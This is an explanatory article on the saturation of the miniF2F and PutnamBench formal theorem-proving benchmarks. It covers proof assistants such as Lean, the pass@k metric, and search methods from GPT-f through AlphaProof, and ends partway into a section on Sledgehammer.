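# The saturation of the formal theorem-proving benchmarks miniF2F and PutnamBench

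## What miniF2F and PutnamBench ask a prover to do

miniF2F is a set of school and olympiad problems for which a computer can check every proof. The best AI systems proved about 30% of its test problems in 2021 and nearly all of them in 2025. PutnamBench is a harder set from an undergraduate competition. The best score on it rose from under 1% in mid-2024 to all 672 problems in August 2026.

Both benchmarks consist of competition problems that people translated into formal statements in the language of a proof assistant, without proofs. An AI system, called a formal prover, has to write the proofs. A program accepts or rejects each proof, with no partial credit, and the score is the share of problems with an accepted proof.

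### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a programming language with a checker. The user states a theorem and writes a proof in the language, and the checker reports an error if a step does not follow. Most recent AI work uses Lean. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to its reference manual. Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) and Metamath are older systems of the same kind. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), proof assistants appeal to working mathematicians because they remove the need to recheck by hand a proof that one tiny error can invalidate.

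The part of a proof assistant that deserves trust is the kernel, a small program at its centre. In Lean, every proposition is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type. The kernel checks that the term has the right type and does little else. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to Lean, argues that we can believe the output of even a bug-ridden search program, because the kernel checks the finished proof. Lean's kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and check proofs independently. Coq also separates finding a proof from checking it, as Rocq Prover's *Core language* explains.

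Instead of writing kernel terms by hand, most people use tactics, which are commands that perform one proof step or call an automatic procedure. A proof in progress has a list of goals still to prove, each with its available assumptions. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more new goals, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. The tactics build the term that the kernel will check, so a bug in a tactic can produce a confusing error message but not an incorrect proof, according to the *Tactic Proofs* chapter of Lean's manual.

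Proofs in Lean also rely heavily on mathlib, the community library of formalized mathematics. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, put its size at 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, though software generated many of these automatically. A prover may cite anything in the library, and the right theorem can sometimes reduce a page-long proof to a line. Problems on topics the library doesn't cover can be hard even to state.

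Lean uses `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof. A file containing `sorry` still compiles, with a warning, so people can work on the parts of a long proof in any order. The placeholder relies on an axiom that can prove anything, so the Lean manual's chapter *Axioms* rules it out of finished proofs. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals any hidden use of `sorry`. A benchmark problem in Lean is a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, and a prover solves the problem by replacing `sorry` with a proof the kernel accepts.

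The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not mean the same as the original problem. The Lean manual stresses this distinction, and translation errors have affected both benchmarks.

### One problem, line by line

Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam exam asks for a proof that every product *ab* of two integers, each at least 2, is equal to *xy* + *xz* + *yz* + 1 for some positive integers *x*, *y* and *z*. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, translate it into a Lean statement with these parts, in this order:

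| Part of the statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem putnam_1988_b1 :` | Gives the theorem a name |
| `∀ a ≥ 2, ∀ b ≥ 2,` | For all *a* and *b* that are at least 2 |
| `∃ x y z : ℤ,` | there exist integers *x*, *y* and *z* |
| `x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0 ∧` | that are all positive (the sign `∧` stands for "and") |
| `a * b =` | and for which the product *ab* is equal to |
| `x * y + x * z + y * z + 1` | the expression in the problem |
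| `:= by` | Announces that tactics will follow |

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, found this proof on the first of its ten attempts:

| Tactic | What it does | What is left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `intro a ha b hb` | Fixes arbitrary *a* and *b* and names the two assumptions about them `ha` and `hb` | That suitable *x*, *y*, *z* exist |
| `use a - 1, b - 1, 1` | Proposes *x* = *a* − 1, *y* = *b* − 1, *z* = 1 | The four conditions for these values |
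| `constructor`, then `linarith` | Splits off the first condition and proves *a* − 1 > 0 | Three conditions |
| `constructor`, then `linarith` | The same for *b* − 1 > 0 | Two conditions |
| `constructor`, then `linarith` | The same for 1 > 0 | The equation |
| `ring` | Proves the equation | Nothing |

Two of these tactics are automatic procedures. `linarith` derives linear inequalities from the assumptions. According to the Mathlib documentation, `ring` brings both sides of an equation into a standard form and compares them. It does not use the assumptions, as course notes from Imperial College London point out. Here `ring` confirms that (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) + (*a* − 1) + (*b* − 1) + 1 multiplies out to *ab*. For *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, the proposed values are 3, 2 and 1, and 3 · 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12.

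The only mathematical step is choosing the three values in the `use` line. The prover must find these without help from Lean, and a wrong choice leaves a false equation that no tactic can prove. Another system that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested, working in Coq, first proposed 1, 1 and *ab* − 1. These values make the right-hand side 2*ab*, so the system had to choose again.

The checker also rejects proofs for syntax errors. In March 2025, Tsoukalas posted an attempt at the same problem by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini to *PutnamBench* (2024), a long-running thread on the Lean community's chat server. The model chose the right *x*, *y* and *z* but wrote `use x, use y, use z` where Lean expects `use x, y, z`. The attempt scored zero, though a human grader would probably have given it most of the marks.

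### miniF2F

Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) created miniF2F so that provers for different proof assistants could be compared on the same problems. Until then, most groups had tested on theorems held back from their own system's library. "F2F" stands for "formal to formal", meaning that the prover receives a formal statement and returns a formal proof. This format comes from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that uses it to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

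The benchmark has 488 problems in two halves of 244. Developers may tune their systems on the validation half, and the scores that people compare come from the test half. Zheng and colleagues split the problems at random within each type and difficulty level, so the halves have the same make-up:

| Source | Problems in each half |
|---|---|
| IMO | 20 |
| AIME, a US high-school contest | 15 |
| AMC, the US contests that lead up to the AIME | 45 |
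| MATH dataset, algebra | 70 |
| MATH dataset, number theory | 60 |
| Custom exercises of school and undergraduate level | 34 |

MATH is a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems in ordinary English, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. It supplies more than half of miniF2F, while the IMO supplies about one problem in twelve, so the difficulty varies widely. One of the easy problems asks for a proof that 1·3³ + 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 = 53, which takes only arithmetic. Tsoukalas and colleagues later objected that many miniF2F problems can be solved immediately by an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be satisfied. A score of 30% in 2021 therefore did not mean that provers could do 30% of olympiad mathematics. Zheng and colleagues themselves noted that, with a few exceptions, provers could not solve problems needing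 more than two non-trivial steps of reasoning.

Few of the problems involve geometry or combinatorics, because in 2021 the libraries gave little support for stating such problems. When the original problem is to find a number or a set, the formal version usually includes the answer, and the prover only has to prove that it is correct, which is sometimes much easier.

At release, all of miniF2F's statements were available in Metamath and Lean, and some in Isabelle and HOL Light, another proof assistant. GPT-f, a language model that OpenAI trained for theorem proving, proved 29.2% of the test problems in Lean with eight attempts at each, but only 1.6% in Metamath. Metamath has no tactics, so even simple arithmetic takes many small steps. The original Lean statements were in Lean 3, which nobody actively maintains any more and whose code does not run in Lean 4. Volunteers ported them to Lean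 4, and later papers such as *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) report results on that version.

### PutnamBench

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is an annual exam taken by thousands of undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It has two three-hour sessions of six problems each. The maximum score is 120 points, and the median is typically zero, according to UT Austin's *PutnamBench* project page. The problems require a much wider range of mathematics than those in miniF2F, including limits and integrals, matrices, groups and rings.

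Two doctoral students and five undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin wrote PutnamBench's formal statements by hand over several months. Formalizing one problem in one language took about 25 minutes on average, compared with roughly 15 for miniF2F, and a second person checked each translation. The first release covered 640 problems from the 1962 to 2023 exams, all in Lean 4 and Isabelle and 412 in Coq. Algebra and analysis are the most common subjects. The benchmark has few probability problems and a smaller share of geometry than the real exam, because the formal libraries were limited in what they could express.

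About 60% of Putnam problems ask the contestant to find something as well as prove something. Problem B5 of 2008, for example, asks for all continuously differentiable functions *f* from the real numbers to the real numbers such that, for every rational number *q*, *f*(*q*) is rational and has the same denominator as *q*. There is no proposition to prove until someone supplies the answer, which is the functions *x* + *n* and −*x* + *n* for integers *n*. Finding the answer can be most of the work, so PutnamBench keeps it in a separate definition outside the theorem. An evaluator can leave the definition blank, so that the prover has to find the answer and then prove it correct, or fill it in and ask for the proof alone. Tsoukalas confirmed in the chat thread that the team had filled in the correct answers for the 2024 tests. The published baselines were therefore close to zero even in the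 easier setting.

The Isabelle and Coq sets have stayed at 640 and 412 problems, but the Lean set has grown. It had 640 problems in July 2024 and 657 by March 2025, after contributors added problems, including the 2024 exam. *Reviving DSP* used a snapshot with 644. In *Aleph prover* (2025), a page about its own system, Logical Intelligence reported results out of 660 problems on 30 November 2025. By 22 December the company was reporting them out of 672, the present total.

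Older percentages therefore have different denominators, but the effect is small. The leading score before Logical Intelligence's November result, 462 solved problems, is 70.0% of 660 and 68.8% of 672. The maintainers also correct faulty statements as people report them. These corrections are harder to detect from a percentage, because two scores some months apart may refer to slightly different problems even when the totals are the same.

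### The first results on PutnamBench

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the established methods of 2024 in each language. They gave GPT-4o a few examples and asked it for complete proofs. COPRA is a program that prompts GPT-4o for one tactic at a time, passes back error messages and can undo a bad step. ReProver is a smaller model trained specifically on Lean that can look up relevant theorems in the library. In Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP), a language model writes an informal proof and turns it into an Isabelle outline, and Sledgehammer tries to fill the gaps. Sledgehammer is Isabelle's own automation, which calls external solvers, and CoqHammer is the corresponding tool for Coq. Tactician predicts Coq tactics from earlier proofs.

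| Language | Method | Effort per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | GPT-4o | 10 attempts | 1 of 640 |
| Lean | COPRA | 1 search, up to 60 model queries | 1 of 640 |
| Lean | ReProver, with or without look-up | standard search settings | 0 of 640 |
| Isabelle | GPT-4o | 10 attempts | 1 of 640 |
| Isabelle | DSP | 10 attempts | 4 of 640 |
| Isabelle | Sledgehammer | 120 seconds | 3 of 640 |
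| Coq | GPT-4o | 10 attempts | 1 of 412 |
| Coq | COPRA | 1 search, up to 60 model queries | 1 of 412 |
| Coq | Tactician | 600 seconds | 0 of 412 |
| Coq | CoqHammer | 120 seconds | 0 of 412 |

The provers solved six different problems across all languages and methods. In both Lean and Coq, the only problem solved was 1988 B1. Three of the six concern a set with a single binary operation, and Sledgehammer proved those without any language model. In a typical one, 2001 A1, the prover must show that *a*∗(*b*∗*a*) = *b*, given that (*a*∗*b*)∗*a* = *b* for all *a* and *b*. Swapping *a* and *b* in the assumption gives (*b*∗*a*)∗*b* = *a*. Replacing the first *a* in *a*∗(*b*∗*a*) with (*b*∗*a*)∗*b* gives ((*b*∗*a*)∗*b*)∗(*b*∗*a*), which equals *b* by the assumption. The team thought the solved problems were among the easiest ever on the exam.

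Some of the failure had little to do with mathematics. GPT-4o kept writing Lean 3 even when its instructions described the differences from Lean 4 in detail. On the Lean version of 2001 A1, it also assumed that the operation was associative, which is not given in the problem. A model with the same mathematical ability and more practice in Lean 4 would probably have scored somewhat higher, though it is hard to believe that it would have done well.

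Tsoukalas and colleagues went further, arguing that provers of the time could string together standard steps but could seldom invent an intermediate result (a lemma) and build a long proof around it, and that they made poor use of the mathematics already in the libraries. They wrote in their conference slides for *PutnamBench* that progress on both counts would take "significant breakthroughs". The forecast about lemmas has held up fairly well. In the full run of August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) needed an average of about 18 lemmas and theorems per problem.

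### Counting attempts

A language model that samples its output writes a different proof each time, so a score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of *k* attempts. On miniF2F in Lean, GPT-f scored 24.6% at pass@1 and 29.2% at pass@8.

The obvious way to measure pass@*k* is to make *k* attempts at each problem and count the problems with a success. That works, but luck plays a large part when *k* is small. A steadier method is to make *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the successes *c*, and work out how often a random choice of *k* attempts out of the *n* would contain a success. For one problem the estimate is

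pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. Averaging over all the problems gives the score.

Suppose a prover makes four attempts at each of a benchmark's three problems and succeeds zero times on the first, once on the second and three times on the third. For pass@2 (*k* = 2), each problem has C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs of attempts. On the first problem, every pair fails, so the estimate is 0. On the second, C(3, 2) = 3 pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. On the third, only one attempt failed, so every pair contains a success and the estimate is 1. Averaging the three estimates gives a pass@2 of 50%. The same twelve attempts give a pass@1 of 33% and a pass@4 of 67%.

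The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then any *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the fraction in the formula is an average over such groups. Replacing *p* with *c*/*n* and computing 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k* gives an estimate that is too low on average for *k* above 1, because (1 − *p*)^*k* is a convex function of *p*. On the second problem above, it gives 0.44 instead of 0.5. When *n* equals *k*, the unbiased formula gives 1 for a problem with any success and 0 for a problem with none.

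Pass@*k* does not specify how large an attempt can be. One COPRA search could make 60 calls to GPT-4o, while one GPT-4o attempt was a single call. Attempts have since become much larger. In its 672-problem evaluation, Logical Intelligence launched each problem once per run, and the system called Lean's checker 2,538 times per problem on average. In a chat discussion that Xue (2026) took part in, one participant noted that *k* is no longer well defined for a model that can call the Lean compiler, read the errors and revise its proof.

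### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. This takes more than one good result. A single score of 100% shows that a machine can prove every statement in the set at some cost, but the benchmark can still rank the other systems. On 22 December 2025, Logical Intelligence had solved 637 of 672 PutnamBench problems (95%) and gave the previous best as 462 of 660 (70%), so the benchmark still separated systems even though the leader was near the maximum. Once several systems have full scores, they differ only in cost, time and number of attempts, which the headline percentage leaves out.

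Near the top, a few problems also begin to matter. Each miniF2F test problem is worth 0.41 of a percentage point, so 99% and 100% are only two or three problems apart, and the statements of those problems may contain errors. A false statement has no proof, so the highest possible score is below 100% until someone corrects it. Logical Intelligence's full score on PutnamBench came with corrections to 28 statements.

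## Searching for a proof one step at a time

GPT-f, the model that scored 29.2% on miniF2F in 2021, writes a proof one tactic at a time. OpenAI trained it on human proofs split into pairs, each containing a proof state (the remaining goals and their assumptions) and the tactic that came next. To prove a new theorem, a search program gives the model the current state and samples several tactics. The proof assistant runs them all. The program discards the tactics that cause errors and adds the states produced by the rest to a tree whose root is the original theorem. It then picks a state from the tree and samples tactics for it, which researchers call expanding the state. The search ends when some state has no goals left or the program reaches its search limit.

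Step-by-step search was still the mainstream approach in October 2024, according to *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Systems differed mainly in how they chose the next state and where their training data came from. The choice of state matters because the search tree grows exponentially. With eight usable tactics at every state, there are 32,768 states five steps down.

### Best-first search

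GPT-f's search scores each state and always expands the highest-scoring state it hasn't yet expanded. According to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024), the score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tactics leading to that state. Multiplying the probabilities would rank the states in the same order, so the example below uses products.

The theorem is that *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k* whenever *n* ≤ *m*, for natural numbers. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, give a Lean proof of it by induction on *k*. The probabilities and the failed branches here are invented:

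| Expansion | State expanded | Tactic (probability) | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theorem | Rewrite *n* + *k* as *k* + *n* (0.5) | New goal *k* + *n* ≤ *m* + *k* | 0.50 |
| 1 | The theorem | `induction k` (0.3) | Two goals, the case *k* = 0 and the induction step | 0.30 |
| 1 | The theorem | `exact h₀`, which cites the assumption *n* ≤ *m* (0.2) | Error | none |
| 2 | *k* + *n* ≤ *m* + *k* | Rewrite *m* + *k* as *k* + *m* (0.4) | New goal *k* + *n* ≤ *k* + *m* | 0.20 |
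| 3 | The two goals | `exact h₀` (0.9) | Only the induction step remains | 0.27 |
| 4 | The induction step | `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff`, which removes "+ 1" from both sides (0.8) | A goal identical to the induction hypothesis | 0.22 |
| 5 | That goal | `exact k_ih`, which cites the hypothesis (0.9) | Proof complete | |

The search first follows the more probable branch, leaves it after one step because 0.30 is greater than 0.20, and finishes the proof by induction.

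A score of this kind can only fall as a proof gets longer. Ten tactics with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of 0.11, so the search will first expand any state that a single tactic reached with a probability of 0.15. This puts long proofs at a disadvantage even when the model gives every step a high probability. Much of the later work on search tried to correct this.

### Why Lean scored so much higher than Metamath

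For the first miniF2F results, Zheng and colleagues allowed each search 128 expansions, with 16 tactics per expansion. GPT-f scored only 1.6% in Metamath. A difference in size or training does not explain the low score, because the Lean and Metamath models both had 700 million parameters and comparable training budgets. GPT-f had also proved 56% of held-out theorems from Metamath's own library, so it could write Metamath proofs.

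The lack of tactics in Metamath held GPT-f back. The proofs it found on the test set averaged 20.3 steps in Metamath and 2.5 in Lean. One Lean tactic can replace hundreds of Metamath steps. For example, one miniF2F problem asks for a proof that *ab* ≤ 1 when *a*² + *b*² = 2. GPT-f proved it in Lean with a single call to `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for nonlinear inequalities, and three hints: the squares of *a*, *b* and *a* − *b* are not negative. The third hint is the important one, because expanding (*a* − *b*)² ≥ 0 gives 2*ab* ≤ *a*² + *b*² = 2, and so *ab* ≤ 1. `nlinarith` fails on this problem without hints, and GPT-f found no proof of it in Metamath.

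Zheng and colleagues also ran a search with no language model, which tried a fixed list of 17 tactics at every state. It proved 44 of the 244 test problems in Lean (18.0%), and still proved 44 with sixteen times as many expansions. GPT-f proved about 60 with one search per problem. Much of GPT-f's score in Lean therefore came from Lean's automation, and the model mostly supplied hints that the automation could not find.

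### Expert iteration

Mathlib contains few proofs of competition problems, so a model trained on it gets little practice at them. Writing formal statements is much cheaper than writing proofs. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, had GPT-f produce its own training proofs from a large set of statements. Each round of their loop, called expert iteration, had three steps:

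1. Search for a proof of every statement, with 512 expansions and 8 tactics per expansion.
2. Keep the proofs that Lean accepts and add them, without duplicates, to the human proofs and those from earlier rounds.
3. Retrain the model on the enlarged collection and use it for the next round.

They also replaced the probability score with a value estimate, a separate prediction of how close a state is to a proof. For each state, the model assigns probabilities to 11 buckets. Bucket 0 means that no proof is likely, bucket 1 means a proof of more than 20 tactics, and bucket 10 means the shortest proofs. The probability-weighted average of the buckets, scaled to run from 0 to 1, determines which state the search expands next. A state with half its probability on bucket 0 and half on bucket 10 gets 0.5. The training examples come from the searches themselves, including goals that a successful search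 visited but never proved.

The loop needs statements of varied difficulty, because a model learns nothing from problems that it never solves. To test this, Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities by combining known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, to different depths. Expert iteration eventually proved six statements at the greatest depth without training on any human proofs at that depth. A control run that repeated the searches without retraining proved none of them. This is good evidence that the improvement came from retraining and not just from more searching.

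The effect was smaller on miniF2F. Polu and colleagues added 327 textbook and competition problems, which they formalized by hand. The final model proved 29.6% of the test problems with one search per problem and 36.6% with 64, up from 25.9% and 33.6% for the model they started from. The full run took about 2,000 days of computing on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). During the run, the model proved only 100 of the 327 added problems, which suggests that the gaps in difficulty between them were too large. The team also reported that the model still could not reliably chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

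### HyperTree Proof Search

A tactic such as `induction k` leaves two goals, and both must be proved. GPT-f's search keeps them together in one state. Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, separated such goals where possible and designed a search that accounts for the need to solve them all. Their method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which the program AlphaZero used to play chess and Go. The search repeats three phases.

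In the selection phase, the search starts at the theorem and chooses the tactic *t* at each goal *g* with the largest value of

Q(*g*, *t*) + *c* · P(*t* | *g*) · √(total visits to *g*) / (1 + N(*g*, *t*)).

Q is the tactic's average value over earlier visits, P is the probability that the model gives it, N is the number of times the search has chosen it, and *c* is a constant that sets how much to explore. If the tactic leads to several goals, the search follows all of them and ends with a partial proof. The expansion phase samples new tactics for every unfinished goal in it.

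The last phase updates the values. A solved goal counts as 1 and a goal with no working tactic as 0. For the rest, a second output of the network, the critic, estimates the probability that a proof can be found. The value of a tactic is the product of the values of its goals. Suppose a tactic leaves two goals. The first then splits into a solved goal and one with an estimated value of 0.1, while the second has an estimated value of 0.6. The tactic's value is 1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so a single unpromising goal is enough to make the value low.

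Suppose the search has chosen this tactic eight times, its average value is still 0.06, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. A second tactic has a probability of 0.2, but its one visit returned a value of 0.3. With *c* = 1 and nine visits in total, the first tactic scores 0.06 + 0.6 · 3/9 = 0.26 and the second scores 0.3 + 0.2 · 3/2 = 0.60. The search switches to the second tactic, which best-first search by probability would have ranked lower.

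Lample and colleagues trained the model continuously. While 200 provers ran searches, 32 trainers updated the model on the results, and the provers loaded a new copy every five minutes. They trained the critic on the values that the searches had computed. In a simplified environment of mathematical identities, the system proved 78.1% with this critic and 65.6% with none. It proved 63.1% with a critic trained to give 0 to every unsolved goal, because many of those goals had proofs.

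With 64 searches per problem, the system proved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems. The paper's more prominent figure, 58.6%, is for the validation half. It is not comparable with test scores, because the system trained on those statements and the figure counts every problem it solved at any time during training. Efficiency improved more clearly than the score did. After 230 A100-days of training on Polu's added problems, the system proved 38.9% of the test set, more than Polu's model proved after about 2,000 A100-days.

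### More data and larger search budgets

By late 2024 the leading step-by-step provers used models of 7 billion parameters, about ten times the size of GPT-f. Size alone was not the reason for their better scores. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, the general mathematical model Llemma proved 26.2% of the miniF2F test problems with 7 billion parameters and 25.8% with 34 billion. More practice statements and far larger searches had a greater effect:

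| System | Searches × expansions × tactics | Most tactics tried per problem | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f (2021) | 8 × 128 × 16 | 16,384 | 29.2% |
| GPT-f with expert iteration (2022) | 64 × 512 × 8 | 262,144 | 36.6% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver (2024) | 256 × 600 × 32 | 4,915,200 | 65.9% |
| BFS-Prover (2025) | 2,048 × 600 × 2 | 2,457,600 | 70.8% |

InternLM2.5-StepProver, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was trained on about 82,000 statements that software had translated into Lean. Some of the translations were false, so the system tried both to prove and to disprove each statement. Its critic, which scores proof states, was trained on pairs of states to score a state higher if it was nearer the end of a proof, or if it was on the successful path and its neighbour had failed. During training, best-first search found proofs with an average length of 1.66 steps, while search guided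 by the critic found proofs averaging 4.44 steps. On miniF2F, best-first search alone proved 59.4% of the problems, and using the critic for half of the searches raised this to 65.9%. On PutnamBench, the system proved 6 of 640 problems with only two searches per problem.

Other groups tried to improve the individual steps. The model in *Lean-STaR* (2024) writes a short informal thought before each tactic. It reached 45.4% on miniF2F, compared with 43.0% for the same base model trained by expert iteration without the thoughts.

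ByteDance's *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) went back to best-first search without a critic. It corrected the bias against long proofs by dividing the sum of log-probabilities by *L*^α, where *L* is the number of tactics so far and α is between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the ten tactics with a probability of 0.8 each have a sum of −2.23, and the single tactic with a probability of 0.15 has −1.90. With α = 0.5, the scores become −0.71 and −1.90, so the longer path ranks higher.

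In each round of training, the team also removed the statements that the current model could already prove with its highest-probability tactics, so that it learned only from harder ones. They also trained it to prefer tactics that had worked over tactics that had caused Lean errors in the same state, but this added less than half a percentage point, which is within the variation between repeated runs. BFS-Prover scored 70.8% in the setting shown in the table and 72.95% when the team combined searches with several values of α.

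Xin and colleagues took this as evidence that a prover needs neither a critic nor Monte Carlo tree search. Their comparison does not isolate the search method, because BFS-Prover also had a different base model and about 900,000 practice statements. When Wu's team had earlier compared the two searches using the same model, the critic helped. A newer experiment supports Xin's conclusion, though. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) switched off only the value estimates in their Monte Carlo prover. It then proved 193 miniF2F problems instead of 195, with slightly longer proofs. Perhaps a critic matters less once the model's suggestions are good.

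BFS-Prover kept improving with more search, but slowly. Its score rose from 65.0% with 64 searches per problem to 70.8% with 2,048, or about 1.2 points each time the number of searches doubled.

### AlphaProof

The strongest step-by-step prover was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. The full method appeared in *Nature* sixteen months later, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). AlphaProof has 3 billion parameters, fewer than InternLM2.5-StepProver or BFS-Prover, but the paper describes training on a far larger scale.

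A version of Google's Gemini model turned about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, producing multiple translations of each problem. Many translations were wrong, but the system could still try to prove or disprove them. A scheduler concentrated on statements that the system solved only some of the time, and gave a problem more search after each failure. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (days of computing on one of Google's AI chips), and the main training run took about 80,000.

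AlphaProof's search resembles Lample's but measures value in steps. Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, and the network estimates how many tactics remain. For an estimate of n tactics, Q = γ^(n−1), with γ slightly below 1, so a state one tactic from the end has Q = 1. When a tactic leaves several goals, its value depends only on the goal with the longest remaining proof, and the search works first on the goal that looks hardest. According to Hubert and colleagues, this rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The search also samples more tactics at states it visits often, in case the first batch missed the right one.

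When search fails to find a proof, AlphaProof trains further on the problem itself. Gemini writes variants of the statement, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, then writes variants of the promising ones, producing hundreds of thousands in total. A copy of the trained network then trains on these and the original, using the same loop of search and learning as before, until it proves the original or the compute budget runs out. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

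| Computing per problem | miniF2F test | PutnamBench, 189 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 39.4% |
| Training at test time, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 45.5% |
| Training at test time, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 56.1% |

On miniF2F, AlphaProof achieved a nearly full score with two minutes on one chip, and a score of 99.6% leaves one of the 244 problems unsolved. DeepMind had corrected faulty statements in the version it used, so these scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. On PutnamBench, scores still differed clearly between settings. The 189 held-out problems come from the exams of even-numbered years since 1990, and AlphaProof had trained on the rest of the benchmark. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best earlier prover in the paper's comparison, had solved 5.3% of the held-out problems.

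The result in the last row of the table took about 94,500 TPU-days, an average of 500 for each of the 189 Putnam problems. That is more than AlphaProof's main training run. At the IMO, AlphaProof needed two to three days of training for each of the three problems it solved, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. On a larger set of past IMO problems, it proved more than 70% of the problems in both algebra and number theory but only 20% in combinatorics, even with the largest compute budget.

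### Strengths and costs

A step-by-step prover works from the exact state after every tactic, so it never has to predict what Lean will do, and a bad tactic wastes one short sample instead of a whole proof. This suits small models and problems where the main difficulty is finding the right hint for an automatic procedure. BFS-Prover proved a 1964 IMO inequality about the sides of a triangle with one call to `nlinarith` and three squares as hints, much as GPT-f had done on an easier problem in 2021. AlphaProof could also reject many false statements quickly. Gemini generated 500 possible answers for each of the 2024 IMO problems P1 and P2, and AlphaProof disproved 99% and 98% of the wrong ones within ten minutes per answer, though it disproved only 7% for P6.

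A drawback of step-by-step search is that Lean has to run constantly alongside the model. Lample's 200 provers used 48 processor cores each, or 9,600 in total. Wu's team used 21,364 processor-days on their practice statements, and 98.5% of that time went to statements that the system never proved or disproved. *Lean-STaR* reports Lean's slow speed as a limitation because it can hold up expert iteration.

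Large models are also awkward to use in a tree search because it needs a new sample at every step. Polu and colleagues found that a bigger model did better per search, but a smaller one often solved more with the same amount of computing. Xin and colleagues gave a similar reason for keeping their model at 7 billion parameters. Developers of step-by-step provers therefore had trouble benefiting from larger models with long chains of reasoning, just as those models were improving quickly.

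Whole-proof generation avoids much of this, because the model writes a complete proof and Lean checks it once. It can also use the same training loop. *Prover Agent* (2025) describes how whole-proof systems adopted expert iteration and reinforcement learning, with the checker's result as the reward. In Wu's comparison, adding a tree search to DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which already wrote whole proofs, raised its miniF2F score only from 60.2% to 62.7% at the same budget. AlphaProof's results showed that step-by-step search could go much further, but Hubert and colleagues themselves thought training on that scale was probably beyond most academic groups.

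Some open groups have continued with the method using less compute. Wang's team trained Reaper-1, a prover with 1.7 billion parameters and an AlphaProof-style search, using 60 A100-days of reinforcement learning. It proves 79.9% of miniF2F with 32 searches per problem, and 21 of 660 PutnamBench problems. In the team's comparison, the whole-proof model Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proves 84.6% of miniF2F and 25 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts, and Pythagoras-Prover-4B proves 86.1% of miniF2F.

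Reaper-1 also learned to write larger pieces of a proof at once during training, because the reward favoured fewer steps. On problems it could solve at every stage, its average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the typical step grew from 19 characters to 66. Nearly a quarter of the later steps chained several tactics, and Lean took more than three times as long to run a typical step as it had earlier in training.

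## Turning informal proofs into Isabelle proofs

GPT-f and its successors learned from formal proofs, which were scarce. The largest collection in 2022, Isabelle's, was less than 0.6 GB, while textbooks and the web held far more mathematics in ordinary language. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) set out to use those informal proofs. They chose Isabelle partly for the size of its collection and partly because its proof language, Isar, suits outlines, since the author writes a series of intermediate claims and justifies each one separately. They also chose it for Sledgehammer, the automation behind much of the early progress in Isabelle.

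### Sledgehammer and Thor

Many small steps in a formal proof depend on facts from the library, and language models of the time were bad at finding those facts. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs has more than 200,000 theorems, far too many to fit in a model's input. In *Thor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that when their model wrote a step that cited library facts, the step advanced the proof only 1.9% of the time, compared with 28.2% for steps that cited none.

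Sledgehammer automates this part of the work. It translates the current goal, along with hundreds of possibly relevant facts, into a simpler logic and sends them to several external programs called automatic theorem provers. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer picks out the facts the proof used and rebuilds the proof inside Isabelle for the kernel to check.

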